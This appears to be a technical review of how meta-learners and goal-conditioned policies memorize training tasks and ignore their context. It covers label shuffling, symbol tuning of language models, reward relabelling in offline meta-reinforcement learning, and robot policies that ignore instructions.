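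Suppose the pose problem uses whole degrees and four equally likely keys, which add 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees to every label in a task. The entropy of the key is 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A network that has memorized a training object may have stored the original label of a query picture, say 40 degrees, but the right answer is now 40, 130, 220 or 310, so H(Y|X) has risen from 0 to 2 bits. The support set provides these 2 bits. If a support picture whose original label was 100 degrees now has the label 190, the key is 90 and the answer to the query is 130.

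The condition fails if different keys have the same effect. With only two labels, shifting each label by 0 or 2 places changes nothing, so four such keys add 1 bit instead of 2. The condition also fails if an input has several possible answers. In the earlier example where 90% of patients need drug A and the rest drug B, swapping the two names in half the tasks makes both answers equally likely. This raises the uncertainty by only 0.53 bits, from 0.47 to 1, although the key has an entropy of 1 bit. Rajendran and colleagues don't expect this to matter much in practice, since most datasets have one label per input.

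Shuffling five class numbers doesn't strictly meet the condition either. There are 120 possible orders, so the key has an entropy of 6.9 bits, but each class gets any given number in 24 of those orders, so H(Y|X) rises by only 2.3 bits. The larger key still has an advantage over a smaller one. Shifting all five numbers by the same random amount would also raise H(Y|X) by 2.3 bits, but a network that had memorized the original numbering could work out the shift from a single support picture. It would never have to match the query with a support picture of the same class, which is the skill it needs for new classes. The theorem specifies how much information the support set must supply, but doesn't determine what the network will learn by using it.

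### Separating conflict from variety

The standard procedure makes tasks conflict, but it also repeatedly regroups the classes. To separate the two effects, Rajendran and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the same data. The first kept the classes in fixed groups with fixed labels, the second kept the groups but shuffled the labels within each group, and the third, the standard procedure, also drew new groups. With the 64 training classes of Mini-ImageNet in groups of five, there are 12 complete tasks in the first version, 1,440 in the second and about 915 million in the third.

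The table gives accuracy on new classes with one labelled example per class:

| Problem and method | Fixed labels | Shuffled within groups | Regrouped and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, prototypical network | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, matching network | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| D'Claw, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |

Shuffling labels within groups accounts for 12.5 of the 15.8 points MAML gained on Mini-ImageNet, so conflict between tasks mattered more than variety. Both versions used the same photographs and groups, so the result is strong evidence that fixed labels caused most of the failure.

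Prototypical and matching networks compare the query with the support images, so renumbering the classes can't change what they learn. Their accuracy rose only when the groups of classes changed. With regrouping, a network must distinguish each class from many others instead of the same four, which reduces the learner overfitting that conflicting labels alone don't remove.

Rajendran and colleagues collected the D'Claw data to check the effect outside the standard benchmarks. They photographed ten objects between the fingers of a robotic claw, and the network had to decide whether each object was the right way round. Random guessing would be right half the time. Both kinds of shuffling helped on this data too, though each test used only two new objects. The results are averages over three ways of dividing the data.

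### Shifting the angles in the pose problem

Angles have no class numbers to shuffle, so for the pose problem Rajendran and colleagues added the same random amount to all the angles in a task. For MAML they drew the shift from 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 10, which corresponds to 0, 9, 18 and 27 degrees. For CNP they drew it from a continuous range, with angles above 10 starting again from 0. The mean squared errors on new objects, from Rajendran and colleagues, were:

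| Method | Original labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| MAML with weight decay | 5.39 | 4.99 |
| MAML without weight decay | 3.74 | 2.34 |
| MAML with random weights and KL penalty | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| MAML with random weights, no KL penalty | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| CNP | 8.48 | 2.51 |
| CNP with weight penalty | 2.89 | 2.51 |

Shifting the labels reduced the error in every row, and for plain CNP it helped more than the weight penalty did. With shifted labels, adding the penalty to CNP did not reduce the error further. MAML did improve further, apparently from drawing the weights at random, since the version without the KL penalty did at least as well. Even the best result corresponds to a typical error of about 46 degrees.

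The shifts for MAML were small. A network that memorized every object and always guessed the middle of the four shifts would have an expected squared error of only 0.08 on the training tasks. The shifts still helped, possibly because the network can't eliminate this error without using the support set, so the gradient towards using it persists.

Too much noise hurt performance. When Rajendran and colleagues drew MAML's shifts from a continuous range, the gap between training and test error narrowed, but the network underfitted and did worse on the training tasks too. They suspect that the gradients became too noisy for the network and its training settings, and suggest that a larger network might help. Plain MAML did best with two possible shifts and the version with random weights did best with four, and error rose with more shifts than that. The amount of augmentation therefore needs tuning,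 as the strength of a penalty does.

### Whether the key resembles a new task

Yao and colleagues object that a shared shift is too easy to learn, because MAML's inner loop only has to change the bias, the constant that the last layer adds to its output. A network could therefore store all 50 reference orientations, estimate the shift from the support set and add it to the stored answer. Such a network would depend on the support set in every training task. But on a new object, its output before the shift might be wrong by a different amount in each picture, and no single shift could correct that.

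The objection is strongest when there are few keys. The angle of a new object has about 8.5 bits of uncertainty, but the angle of a memorized object with four possible shifts has only 2, so stored orientations still supply the other 6.5. MAML could not handle the noise of making all 360 shifts equally likely, however, which would have made a stored orientation uninformative without the support set and training objects like new ones in this respect.

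In *What Matters For Meta-Learning Vision Regression Tasks?* (2022), Gao, Ziesche and colleagues tested shifted labels on more problems. On the original pose data, the shifts cut the error from 1.69 to 1.02 for MAML and from 5.28 to 1.98 for CNP, and both methods did better with shifted labels than with the weight penalty. The benefit was smaller on a new set of pose tasks with 1,350 training objects. For a CNP that uses attention to weigh the labelled pictures, the error fell only from 8.2 to 7.9 degrees on new objects from familiar categories, and did not fall on new categories.

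Shifting the labels made the results worse in another problem studied by Gao and colleagues. Each image showed two objects, the support set indicated which one to find, and the network had to output its position. They moved all the positions in a task by the same random distance of 0 to 16 pixels in each direction. There are 289 possible shifts, or about 8.2 bits of entropy if they are equally likely. The error of one CNP on new objects rose from 5.1 to 6.2 pixels.

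H(Y|X) increased in both problems, so the increase can't explain why the results differed. Gao and colleagues point out that a shift in the pose problem produces a new reference orientation, as a new object does. In the location problem, the origin of the coordinates never changes at test time, so the network had to learn to recover shifts that occurred only in training, as well as to find the right object. Rajendran and colleagues likewise caution that augmentation can reduce the mismatch between training tasks and new tasks without eliminating it.

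### Task augmentation by mixing examples

Yao and colleagues set two requirements for an augmentation. It should make the network's predictions depend more on the support set, and the altered query examples should provide the starting weights with information that the original ones did not:

I(θ₀; D′_query | D_query) > 0.

θ₀ is MAML's starting weights, and D_query and D′_query are the query set before and after augmentation. Yao and colleagues prove that a shared shift of the labels does not meet the second requirement.

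Their alternative, MetaMix, blends support and query examples after the inner loop. At a random layer of the network, it combines the features of a support example and a query example using a random weight λ between 0 and 1, and it combines their labels in the same proportion. If the support label is 2, the query label is 6 and the support example gets a weight of 0.25, the new label is 5. The outer loop then measures the loss on these blends. For classification, MetaMix can be combined with Channel Shuffle, which replaces some of the features of one class with those of another, using the same replacements in the support and query sets. The resulting artificial class keeps the original label.

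With 15 labelled pictures per object, MetaMix reduced MAML's pose error from 2.41 to 2.00, compared with 2.15 for shifted labels and 2.28 for the weight penalty. The 95% confidence intervals of these three methods overlap, so their order is uncertain. MetaMix also improved the strongest meta-learning baseline in all four groups of drug test assays. In the first group, the squared correlation between predicted and measured activity rose from 0.367 to 0.413. Blending query examples only with one another reached 0.388, so about half of that gain didn't require the support set.

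The argument that MetaMix prevents memorization is weakest for the networks that memorize most. Yao and colleagues calculate that MetaMix increases dependence on the support set by H(Ŷ_s|θ₀,X_s), the uncertainty of the starting network's predictions for the support examples. They consider this unlikely to be zero because the starting weights rarely fit the support set. But a network that has memorized its tasks does fit the support set before adaptation, which makes this uncertainty small. MetaMix also leaves the original labels unchanged, so it doesn't make the original tasks conflict. Its results may come as much from more varied training data as from greater use of the context.

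*Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) uses relabelling for a different purpose. It treats two copies of a task with differently shuffled labels as the same task, and trains a network to represent them similarly. A representation that ignored the labelling completely could identify the type of task but not which label goes with which class, so the network would have to get the current labels from the support examples in some other way.

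### Symbol tuning of language models

A language model can often ignore the labelled examples in its prompt for the same reason that a few-shot classifier can. If the prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the review and the instruction are enough to answer. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced symbol tuning, which removes the instruction and replaces the natural labels with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar", so the model has to infer from the examples which symbol stands for which class. The paper describes the method as a form of label augmentation similar to that of Rajendran and colleagues.

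Wei and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Flan-PaLM, a Google language model that had already had training in following instructions. They used 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols, and gave each prompt between 2 and 10 examples per class. They then tested the models on 11 other datasets with four examples per class. When the tests used arbitrary labels, the symbols were ones that had not appeared in tuning. Average accuracy before and after was:

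| Model size (parameters) | Natural labels and instructions | Arbitrary labels, instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

Random guessing would score 42.4%. The gains are much larger when the model needs the examples than when it doesn't, which would be expected if it had learned to use them more. The smallest model lost accuracy on natural labels. Wei and colleagues suggest that overfitting to the symbols may have overridden what it knew about the words.

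They also tested flipped labels, with negative reviews labelled "positive" and vice versa. The original models mostly followed the usual meanings and scored far below chance. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26 to 34 points, but on average only to about chance. The tuning data contained no flipped labels, so the models had practised inferring the meaning of unfamiliar symbols but not ignoring the meaning of familiar words.

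*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests why these are different skills. It identifies a small set of components that read labels from a prompt. Removing feed-forward layers outside that set reduced the margin for the right answer by 3.8 nats with natural labels and by 1.1 nats with arbitrary symbols (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The model thus relies more on the rest of the network when the labels are natural.

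### Arbitrary labels have to keep changing

If "foo" always stood for the same class, a model could learn it like any other word. In *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning*, Agrawal and Ganapathy (2025) compared fixed and changing labels in a model that takes speech and text. They fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of recordings, then tested it on a new task, recognizing what speakers were doing in bank calls, such as asking a question. One training version used fixed symbols such as "alpha" and "beta". Another kept the original class names but shuffled their definitions in every batch, so that "neutral" might mean approval in one batch and criticism in the next. The prompt contained the current definitions, and the examples matched them.

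With five examples of the new task, the model scored 19.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, 22.6 with permanent symbols and 47.0 with shuffled definitions, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. Permanent symbols remove the labels' familiar meaning but don't make the training tasks conflict, which fits their small effect. In the opposite direction, from bank calls to sentiment, changing the labels made little difference: the scores were 42.3, 45.1 and 45.8, respectively. It is unclear why the two directions differ.

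A network may learn the general rule even when tasks don't conflict, if there are enough different symbols. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. Each problem had one complete example followed by two new tokens, and the network had to add the third. In one condition, half of the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B. The network could then tell which rule applied from the example's last token, without comparing it to the first two.

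Networks trained on 100 tokens with permanent roles kept near 100% accuracy on ordinary test problems but failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. Networks with larger vocabularies passed the reversal test even when every training token had a permanent role. Rajendran and colleagues found a similar result on Omniglot, where MAML learned to adapt from 1,200 characters with fixed labels.

However, the number of symbols only roughly predicts success. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) analyses classifiers that must apply a rule to symbols absent from training. These classifiers have trouble when training examples happen to share symbols. If every example uses two names from a list of 10, two examples share at least one name 38% of the time, and with 100 names this falls to 4%. But classifiers trained on sets with the same number of overlaps can generalize differently,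 depending on which examples share symbols. The theory applies to networks in which training changes only the last layer.

### Labels with a fixed meaning

Some labels, such as the drug names in the prescription example, have to keep their meaning. If a program swapped two drug names throughout a patient's history and prescription, the record would remain consistent, but the network could no longer learn which drug usually suits which symptoms. If the history mentioned neither drug, the network also couldn't determine which name stood for which drug.

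In the speech experiments, training with shuffled definitions substantially lowered the model's score on the sentiment task itself. With five examples, the model scored 54.3, compared with 64.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues found that mixing symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction data still brought most of the gains on arbitrary labels, even when symbol-tuning data made up only 16% of the mixture. However, models followed flipped labels better when that share was larger, and the smallest model still lost accuracy on natural labels when trained on the mixture.

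In robotics, arbitrarily permuting the recorded actions would make an arm move in ways that serve no goal, so the conflicting tasks have to make sense. Recomputing the reward for a different goal can create such tasks, for example, as can pairing the same scene with another instruction and the actions it requires.

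## Multi-task reinforcement learning when the state reveals the task

In a goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g), the state s is the query input, the goal g is the context and the action a is the answer. The training goals are mutually exclusive if no policy π(a|s) that ignores the goal earns the highest possible reward under all of them. If the goals are not mutually exclusive, the network can ignore g without losing reward on the training goals.

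Such a policy exists if each training state occurs under only one goal, so that the state reveals the goal. For example, a robot might always open the fridge in one kitchen and the oven in another. Such a policy also exists if the same actions are right for every goal, even when the state gives no information about the goal.

The tasks in HumanoidDir, a popular benchmark, turned out to call for much the same actions, even though each asks a simulated humanoid to run as fast as possible in a different direction. At every step, the humanoid earned 5 points for staying upright plus 0.25 times its speed in the target direction. Li, Vuong and colleagues found in *Multi-task Batch Reinforcement Learning with Metric Learning* (2019) that a policy trained on one direction averaged 993 points on unseen directions, while policies trained separately for each direction averaged 988. Standing upright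 for 200 steps, their episode length for this robot, earns about 1,000 points. When they raised the speed factor from 0.25 to 1.25, the humanoids ran in the target direction and averaged 2,116 points.

Unlike an image classifier, a policy affects its own later inputs. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has to walk to the left or the right end. The correct first step depends on the goal. But if all the training data come from agents that walked straight to their goals, each position other than the middle occurs with only one goal. A policy trained on these data could use the goal for its first step and ignore it afterwards. If the goal then changed partway, the agent would keep walking to the original end.

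### Why benchmarks hide the goal

In meta-reinforcement learning, the context is the agent's record of past transitions, and the query input includes everything in the current observation. If the observation showed the goal, it would reveal the task, and the past transitions would add nothing. Yin and colleagues mention that designers can make tasks mutually exclusive by omitting goal information or shuffling labels.

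Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built this into *Meta-World*, a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. The observation has 39 numbers, including three for the position of the goal. In the simplest meta-learning test, ML1, the arm practises one kind of task, such as pushing an object, with 50 combinations of object and goal positions, and then faces 50 new ones. The benchmark sets those three numbers to zero, so the agent has to find the goal by trial and error. An agent that saw the goal might also succeed at new positions, but its score would measure how well it steers towards a visible target, not how well it learns from experience.

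*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) formalizes the same situation. The task is the only hidden part of the state, and it stays fixed while the agent acts. An optimal agent therefore needs only the visible part of the current state and a belief, the probability of each task given the transitions so far.

Even when the goal is hidden, an agent can memorize the training tasks if something else reveals which task it faces. Meta-World's harder tests, ML10 and ML45, train an agent on 10 or 45 kinds of task and test it on five others. Yu and colleagues vary the positions of the objects, because a network could otherwise memorize that an object in one place is a door and an object in another is a drawer. With varied positions, different kinds of task sometimes look almost the same, such as closing a drawer and pushing a block. Yu and colleagues warn that camera images could bring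 the problem back, because an agent that can infer the task from the image will memorize the training tasks.

Low scores on new tasks aren't enough to show memorization. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the recurrent method RL² succeeded in 86.9% of attempts on the ML10 training tasks and 35.8% on new ones. Either task memorization or learner overfitting could produce that gap. MAML succeeded in 40.7% of attempts on the ML45 training tasks and 39.9% on new ones, so its main difficulty was learning the training tasks.

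Researchers still differ on when to hide the goal from the agent. According to *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), agents see the goal in multi-task learning but not in meta-learning. *METTA* (2026) hides the goal in ML1 but shows it in ML10 and ML45, so the agent mainly has to infer the kind of task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hides the goal in ML45 too, where training covers 45 kinds of task with 100 goals each, so the agent has to infer both the kind of task and the goal. Its method of task inference failed on the five held-out kinds of task. The ML45 scores in the last two papers aren't comparable.

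An agent that is shown the task can still fail on new tasks. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which presents a generator of small grid worlds, hid the rules and goals from the agent in its main experiments but provided them in another. That agent, trained on 65,536 tasks, solved simple new ones but scored close to zero on about a fifth of the 1,024 test tasks.

### Three failures with similar symptoms

Many agents have a task inference module, a network that reads the transitions and outputs a vector z to represent the task. The policy π(a|s,z) then receives z together with the state. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as an attempt to turn a meta-learning problem into an easier multi-task one. Such an agent can pursue the wrong goal for three different reasons:

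- The policy ignores z. Its action in a given state then stays the same when an experimenter changes z.
- The inference module ignores the rewards. Its output z then stays the same when an experimenter changes the rewards in the context but keeps the states and actions.
- The training data don't show that there were several tasks. A single task could have produced all of them, so even a perfect learner could not tell how many there were.

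A policy that does not use z has memorized its tasks in the sense used so far. If the module does not use the rewards, z may represent the wrong task, and the policy may then fail even though it uses z correctly.

### Inferring the task from states and actions alone

Li and colleagues identified the failure to use rewards when training on offline data. The dataset for each training task consisted of transitions from an agent that had learned only that task. In one family of tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to run in a target direction. An agent that learned to run in one direction spent little time where agents with other targets went, so the datasets barely overlapped.

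Li and colleagues first trained a separate policy on each dataset with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an offline method that favors actions similar to those in the data. They then trained one set of networks to reproduce all the separate policies, given the state and the z that the module inferred from a sample of transitions. The separate policies performed well, and the combined networks had a low training loss. But the combined policy performed badly, even on the training tasks, and often made the agent run in the wrong direction.

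Li and colleagues attribute this to the module's training loss. The module should estimate P(task|state, action, reward), but the loss only requires it to tell the datasets apart. When the datasets barely overlap, states and actions are enough for that, so the module learns P(task|state, action) instead.

The error appears when the agent has to collect its own context. Li and colleagues' agents began each test with random actions because they had not yet inferred the task. Suppose the corridor agent's goal is at the left end, its reward falls with every step away from the goal, and its random steps take it to the right. The falling rewards show that the goal is on the left. But positions on the right occurred only in the data for the right-hand goal, so a module that ignores rewards infers that goal, and the agent keeps walking right.

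This is task memorization inside the module. The states S and actions A act as the module's query input, the rewards R as its context, and the task T as its answer. When the tasks' datasets don't overlap, the state and action already determine the task, so I(T;R|S,A) is zero. During random exploration, the same states and actions occur in every task, and only the rewards can distinguish the tasks.

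### Relabelled rewards and the triplet loss

To make the rewards necessary for identifying the task, Li and colleagues created contexts with identical states and actions but different rewards. For each task i, they trained a model to predict the reward from the state and action. They then took transitions c_j from another task j and replaced their rewards with the task i model's predictions. The relabelled transitions, c_j→i, approximate what an agent would have experienced if it had behaved as in task j when the real task was i.

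They trained the module on these sets with a triplet loss, a loss that compares three items at a time:

max{0, d(q(c_j→i), q(c_i)) − d(q(c_j→i), q(c_j)) + m}

Here q(c) is the probability distribution over z that the module infers from the transitions c, d is the KL divergence, and m is a margin, set to 2. The loss is zero only if the module places the relabelled transitions closer to those of task i than to those of task j, by at least the margin. If the distance is 0.5 to task i and 1.5 to task j, the loss is 0.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 1. A module that ignores rewards can't distinguish c_j→i from c_j, so the distance between them is zero and the loss is at least 2.

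Each reward model has to predict rewards in places that its own task's data hardly cover. Li and colleagues therefore trained 20 models per task and discarded transitions on which the predictions differed too much. In a maze, using the true rewards worked only slightly better than using the predicted ones. But all of their tasks had relatively dense rewards, which change gradually as the agent moves and are easier to extrapolate than a reward that appears only at the goal.

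In tests on eight unseen tasks from each of six families, the method earned higher returns (total rewards) in every family than both BCQ with an added inference module and an offline version of PEARL, a standard meta-reinforcement-learning method. Removing relabelling, the triplet loss or both mostly made the method do worse. The comparison used each method's best result during training, so all the returns are somewhat optimistic.

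The exception was WalkerParam, a family of tasks that differ in the physical parameters of a walking robot. On these tasks, the full method did no better than the version without relabelling and the triplet loss, so its advantage over the other methods came from the two-phase training.

The learned networks also sped up further training. On new directions for the humanoid, an agent that started from them needed about 85,000 steps of experience, compared with 350,000 for one that started from random weights.

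### MDP ambiguity

In *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020) ask whether any learner could identify the tasks from the data. They describe each task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards.

Dorfman and colleagues illustrate a problem they call MDP ambiguity with two datasets. One contains paths to a blue circle and the other contains paths to a yellow circle, and the agent receives a reward at the circle in each. The data could come from two tasks with one reward each, or from a single task with rewards at both circles and two agents with different habits. Every recorded transition fits both explanations, and more recordings of the same kind would not show which is correct.

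By their definition, the data are ambiguous if a single MDP, combined with two different policies, could have produced the datasets of two tasks. They also prove a condition that rules this out. For every pair of tasks i and j, there must be a state and action for which

R_i(s,a) ≠ R_j(s,a) or P_i(s′|s,a) ≠ P_j(s′|s,a),

and which occur with positive probability in both datasets. R is the reward and P the probability of moving to the next state s′. In the example, it would be enough if the data for the yellow task included visits to the blue circle without a reward, because no single MDP fits both results.

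If two datasets don't overlap at all, a single MDP could behave like one task in one region and like the other task elsewhere. So the data in Li and colleagues' most extreme case are ambiguous too. The two problems differ when there is some overlap. Suppose 90% of transitions have states and actions that are equally common in two tasks, and the other 10% occur in only one of them. The data can then easily satisfy the condition. But Li and colleagues' module reads 64 transitions at a time. If these are independent draws, the chance that they all come from the shared 90% is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of contexts, the module can identify the task without the rewards, so training does little to make it use them.

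Dorfman and colleagues propose two remedies. In policy replaying, the experimenter trains a policy for each task, then collects every task's data with policies drawn at random from the whole set. The blue task's data then also includes recordings of agents heading for the yellow circle. Policy replaying guarantees identifiable data if each task's own policy sometimes reaches the places where its task differs from the others. It requires new recordings, so they recommend it as a guideline for collecting data.

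Reward relabelling works on existing recordings if the tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward functions are known. It takes a path from task i, computes the rewards that task j would have given, and adds the relabelled path to the data for task j. The environment responds to actions in the same way in both tasks, so the relabelled path is exactly what the agent would have experienced in task j if it had taken the same actions. Relabelling can't handle tasks that differ in their dynamics, such as the direction of the wind, because the same actions would have led to different places.

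*Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses relabelling in online training for a different purpose, which is to share experience between tasks so that the agent needs to collect less. The method chooses a recording's new task by estimating how useful the recording would be for that task, which worked better than choosing at random.

### Results with and without relabelling

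In Dorfman and colleagues' agent, a network reads the transitions so far and outputs a mean and a variance for a vector that represents the task. This output is the agent's belief. The network is trained so that a second network can use the belief to predict the states and rewards of the whole recording. The policy receives the belief and the current state.

The experiments covered seven environments. In four of them, the tasks differ only at places that the recorded agents rarely visited under more than one task. These were a small grid; a point robot and a four-legged robot, each of which had to find a goal on a semicircle; and a round room with a hidden exit. The agent performed poorly in these environments without relabelling or, in the room, without replaying. In the other three, the tasks varied in running speed, the target of a robot arm, or the wind. These differences affect almost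 every step, and the remedies had little effect. The theory predicts this pattern.

It may also explain Li and colleagues' result on WalkerParam. Dorfman and colleagues point out that changing a walking robot's body affects nearly every transition, and that every successful agent walks forward, so the datasets overlap anyway.

On the semicircle, the agent trained with relabelling searched along the arc in its first episode and went straight to the goal in its second. The agents in the training data had mostly gone straight to goals they already knew, so the trained agent had learned a strategy that differed from most of the behaviour in the data. Without relabelling, the agent's belief settled on whichever point of the arc it visited first.

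Relabelling did not make up for a lack of variety in the recorded episodes. The four-legged robot's average return was 172 when the episodes started all over the area, 103 when none started on the semicircle, and 99 when all started from the same point. Adding a more cautious offline learning method raised these figures by only 4 to 14 points.

### Atari games and learning from mistakes

Li and colleagues argue that experiments with Atari video games don't reveal whether a module ignores rewards. Each game looks different, so an agent can recognize the game from the screen and play well either way.

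The argument is sound, but in this case ignoring the rewards goes unnoticed and also does no harm. Yu and colleagues note that multi-task reinforcement learning normally has no separate test tasks. If the agent only plays the games it trained on, it can always identify the right task from the screen. Ignoring the rewards would do harm if a familiar game acquired a new objective, such as avoiding objects that the agent used to collect. The agent would then infer the old objective from the screen, and could learn the new one only from the rewards. Instruction-following robots face the same difficulty when each training scene comes with only one instruction.

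Li and colleagues also argue that online training corrects wrong task inference by itself. Suppose the corridor agent's goal is on the left, but the module infers the right-hand goal and the agent walks right. It earns poor rewards there, and the training program stores these transitions in the data for the left-hand goal. Positions on the right now occur under both goals with different rewards, so the module has to use the rewards to tell the tasks apart. Dorfman and colleagues similarly regard MDP ambiguity as specific to offline learning, because an online agent can explore the states that would resolve it. Both groups base this on reasoning rather than experiments.

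The correction relies on the agent making mistakes. The agent makes them in the corridor because both tasks start in the same place and nothing there reveals the goal. If the walls were always red when the goal was on the left and green when it was on the right, the module could infer every training task from the colour. The agent would then walk to the correct end each time and never collect the overlapping data, however long it trained. If the colours were then swapped, it would walk straight to the wrong end, which is an example of goal misgeneralization.

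A mistake helps distinguish the tasks only if it takes the agent to a state where they differ. Suppose the agent receives a reward only at the goal, sets off in the wrong direction, and runs out of time before reaching the other end. It gets no reward on the way, but neither would an agent whose goal was at that end. The datasets now overlap, but only at states and actions that don't distinguish the tasks.

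Some training methods prevent the mistakes. The tutorial on meta-reinforcement learning describes methods that use privileged information, here the true task, during training. If the policy that collects the data is given the true task, it heads for the right goal every time, and the inference module receives only contexts from correct behaviour. A safety system that stops a robot from approaching the wrong object could have the same effect.

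The correction also does not guarantee success on new tasks. A module trained on ten goals might learn to recognize ten patterns of reward and still misjudge an eleventh goal, which would be learner overfitting.

### Recent work on biased offline data

Offline methods still have trouble when the agent collects its own context. *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares five methods using contexts from the dataset and contexts collected online. In one environment, with online contexts, FOCAL's average return fell from 472 to 113, and that of UNICORN, a later method, fell from 492 to 119. The return of the paper's own method fell less, from 531 to 304. In several other environments the returns barely changed, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the tasks.

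Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, call this problem context distribution shift. They use a decomposition from the work on UNICORN that separates the two sources of information in a context. Let B be the states and actions, which depend on who collected the data, and let F be the rewards and next states, which show how the task responds. The information that z takes from the context is then

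I(Z;B,F) = I(Z;B) + I(Z;F|B).

For a module that has learned P(task|state, action), all the information is in the first term on the right, I(Z;B). The second term, I(Z;F|B), measures the information that rewards and next states add.

*Scrutinize What We Ignore* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that FOCAL's objective amounts to maximizing the whole sum in this decomposition. FOCAL therefore also rewards a module for identifying the task from states and actions. Another method, CORRO, maximizes only I(Z;F|B).

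But an objective can't extract information the data don't contain. In the example with two circles, every recorded visit to either circle brings a reward. The state and action therefore determine the reward across the pooled data, and I(Z;F|B) is zero for every module. Relabelling the recordings or adding new ones would make it positive, because the same visit would then bring a reward in one task and none in the other.

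Zhang and colleagues also describe a problem that can arise even when z contains the right information. Offline methods usually alternate between training the module and training the policy, and each module update changes the z that the policy receives for the same context. Their bound on how much the return improves includes a penalty for the size of this change, so a large module update can cancel out the policy's progress. In their experiments, limiting the change improved performance.

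Several methods from 2026 train the module by prediction. Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* that contrastive methods, which push the representations of different tasks apart, can separate the tasks without capturing how each one works. They instead train the module to predict several steps ahead. Qian and colleagues train a transformer as a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the history. After reading a stretch of real transitions from the task, the model also generates artificial experience for the policy.

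Qian and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on tasks with sparse rewards and on tasks unlike those in training. However, they add FOCAL's loss to their own and say that this makes z depend less on states and actions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which FOCAL's loss encourages that dependence. The world model's predictions may counteract this effect, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

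Prediction doesn't remove MDP ambiguity either. A world model trained on the recordings of the two circles could predict a reward at both without error and without representing two tasks.

The term "MDP ambiguity" has also become less precise. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a policy's difficulty in telling tasks apart when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. The paper's remedy includes a more flexible probability distribution for z, which can represent more complicated families of tasks. This may help a module that describes the tasks too crudely, but it can't resolve the ambiguity that Dorfman and colleagues defined, because that is a property of the data.

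## Robot policies that ignore their instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a goal-conditioned policy that takes camera images as its query input and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", as its context. Engineers build one by adding a part that outputs movements to a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. They expect the VLA to keep the original model's understanding of words. In a familiar scene, however, many VLAs repeat the task they learned there, even when given a different instruction.

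### Imitation with one instruction per scene

VLAs learn mostly by goal-conditioned imitation, with a camera view v as the state, an instruction ℓ as the goal and the demonstrator's next movement a as the action. Many recent VLAs learn by flow matching, in which the training program mixes the recorded movement with random noise a₀,

a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + ta,

for some t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction a − a₀. To act, the policy starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, note that the squared error is lowest when the network predicts the average

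E[a − a₀ | a_t, t, v, ℓ].

If each view occurs with only one instruction, leaving out the instruction ℓ doesn't change this average, so a policy that ignores it can reach the lowest possible loss.

Robot datasets often come close to this condition. According to Lian and colleagues, a human operator usually repeats one task many times in a fixed scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet". The entropy of the instruction given the scene, H(C|X), is then close to zero, so the instruction can add little information about the movement.

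Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this property as scene entropy, which is H(T|X) with the initial scene as X. If every task has the same number of demonstrations and K_s of the K tasks share scene s, it equals

Σ (K_s/K) log₂ K_s.

LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark with a robot arm, has a scene entropy of 0.88 bits. It has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The ten Goal tasks share one scene and contribute (10/40) × log₂ 10, or about 0.83 bits, of that entropy. For the other 30 tasks, the scene almost always determines the task.

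### Policies trained without instructions

To find out how much a policy could achieve from the camera view alone, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instruction masked throughout. They compared its success rate with that of the same kind of model trained normally, on LIBERO and on 24 tabletop tasks from another simulated benchmark, RoboCasa:

| Benchmark | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
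|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

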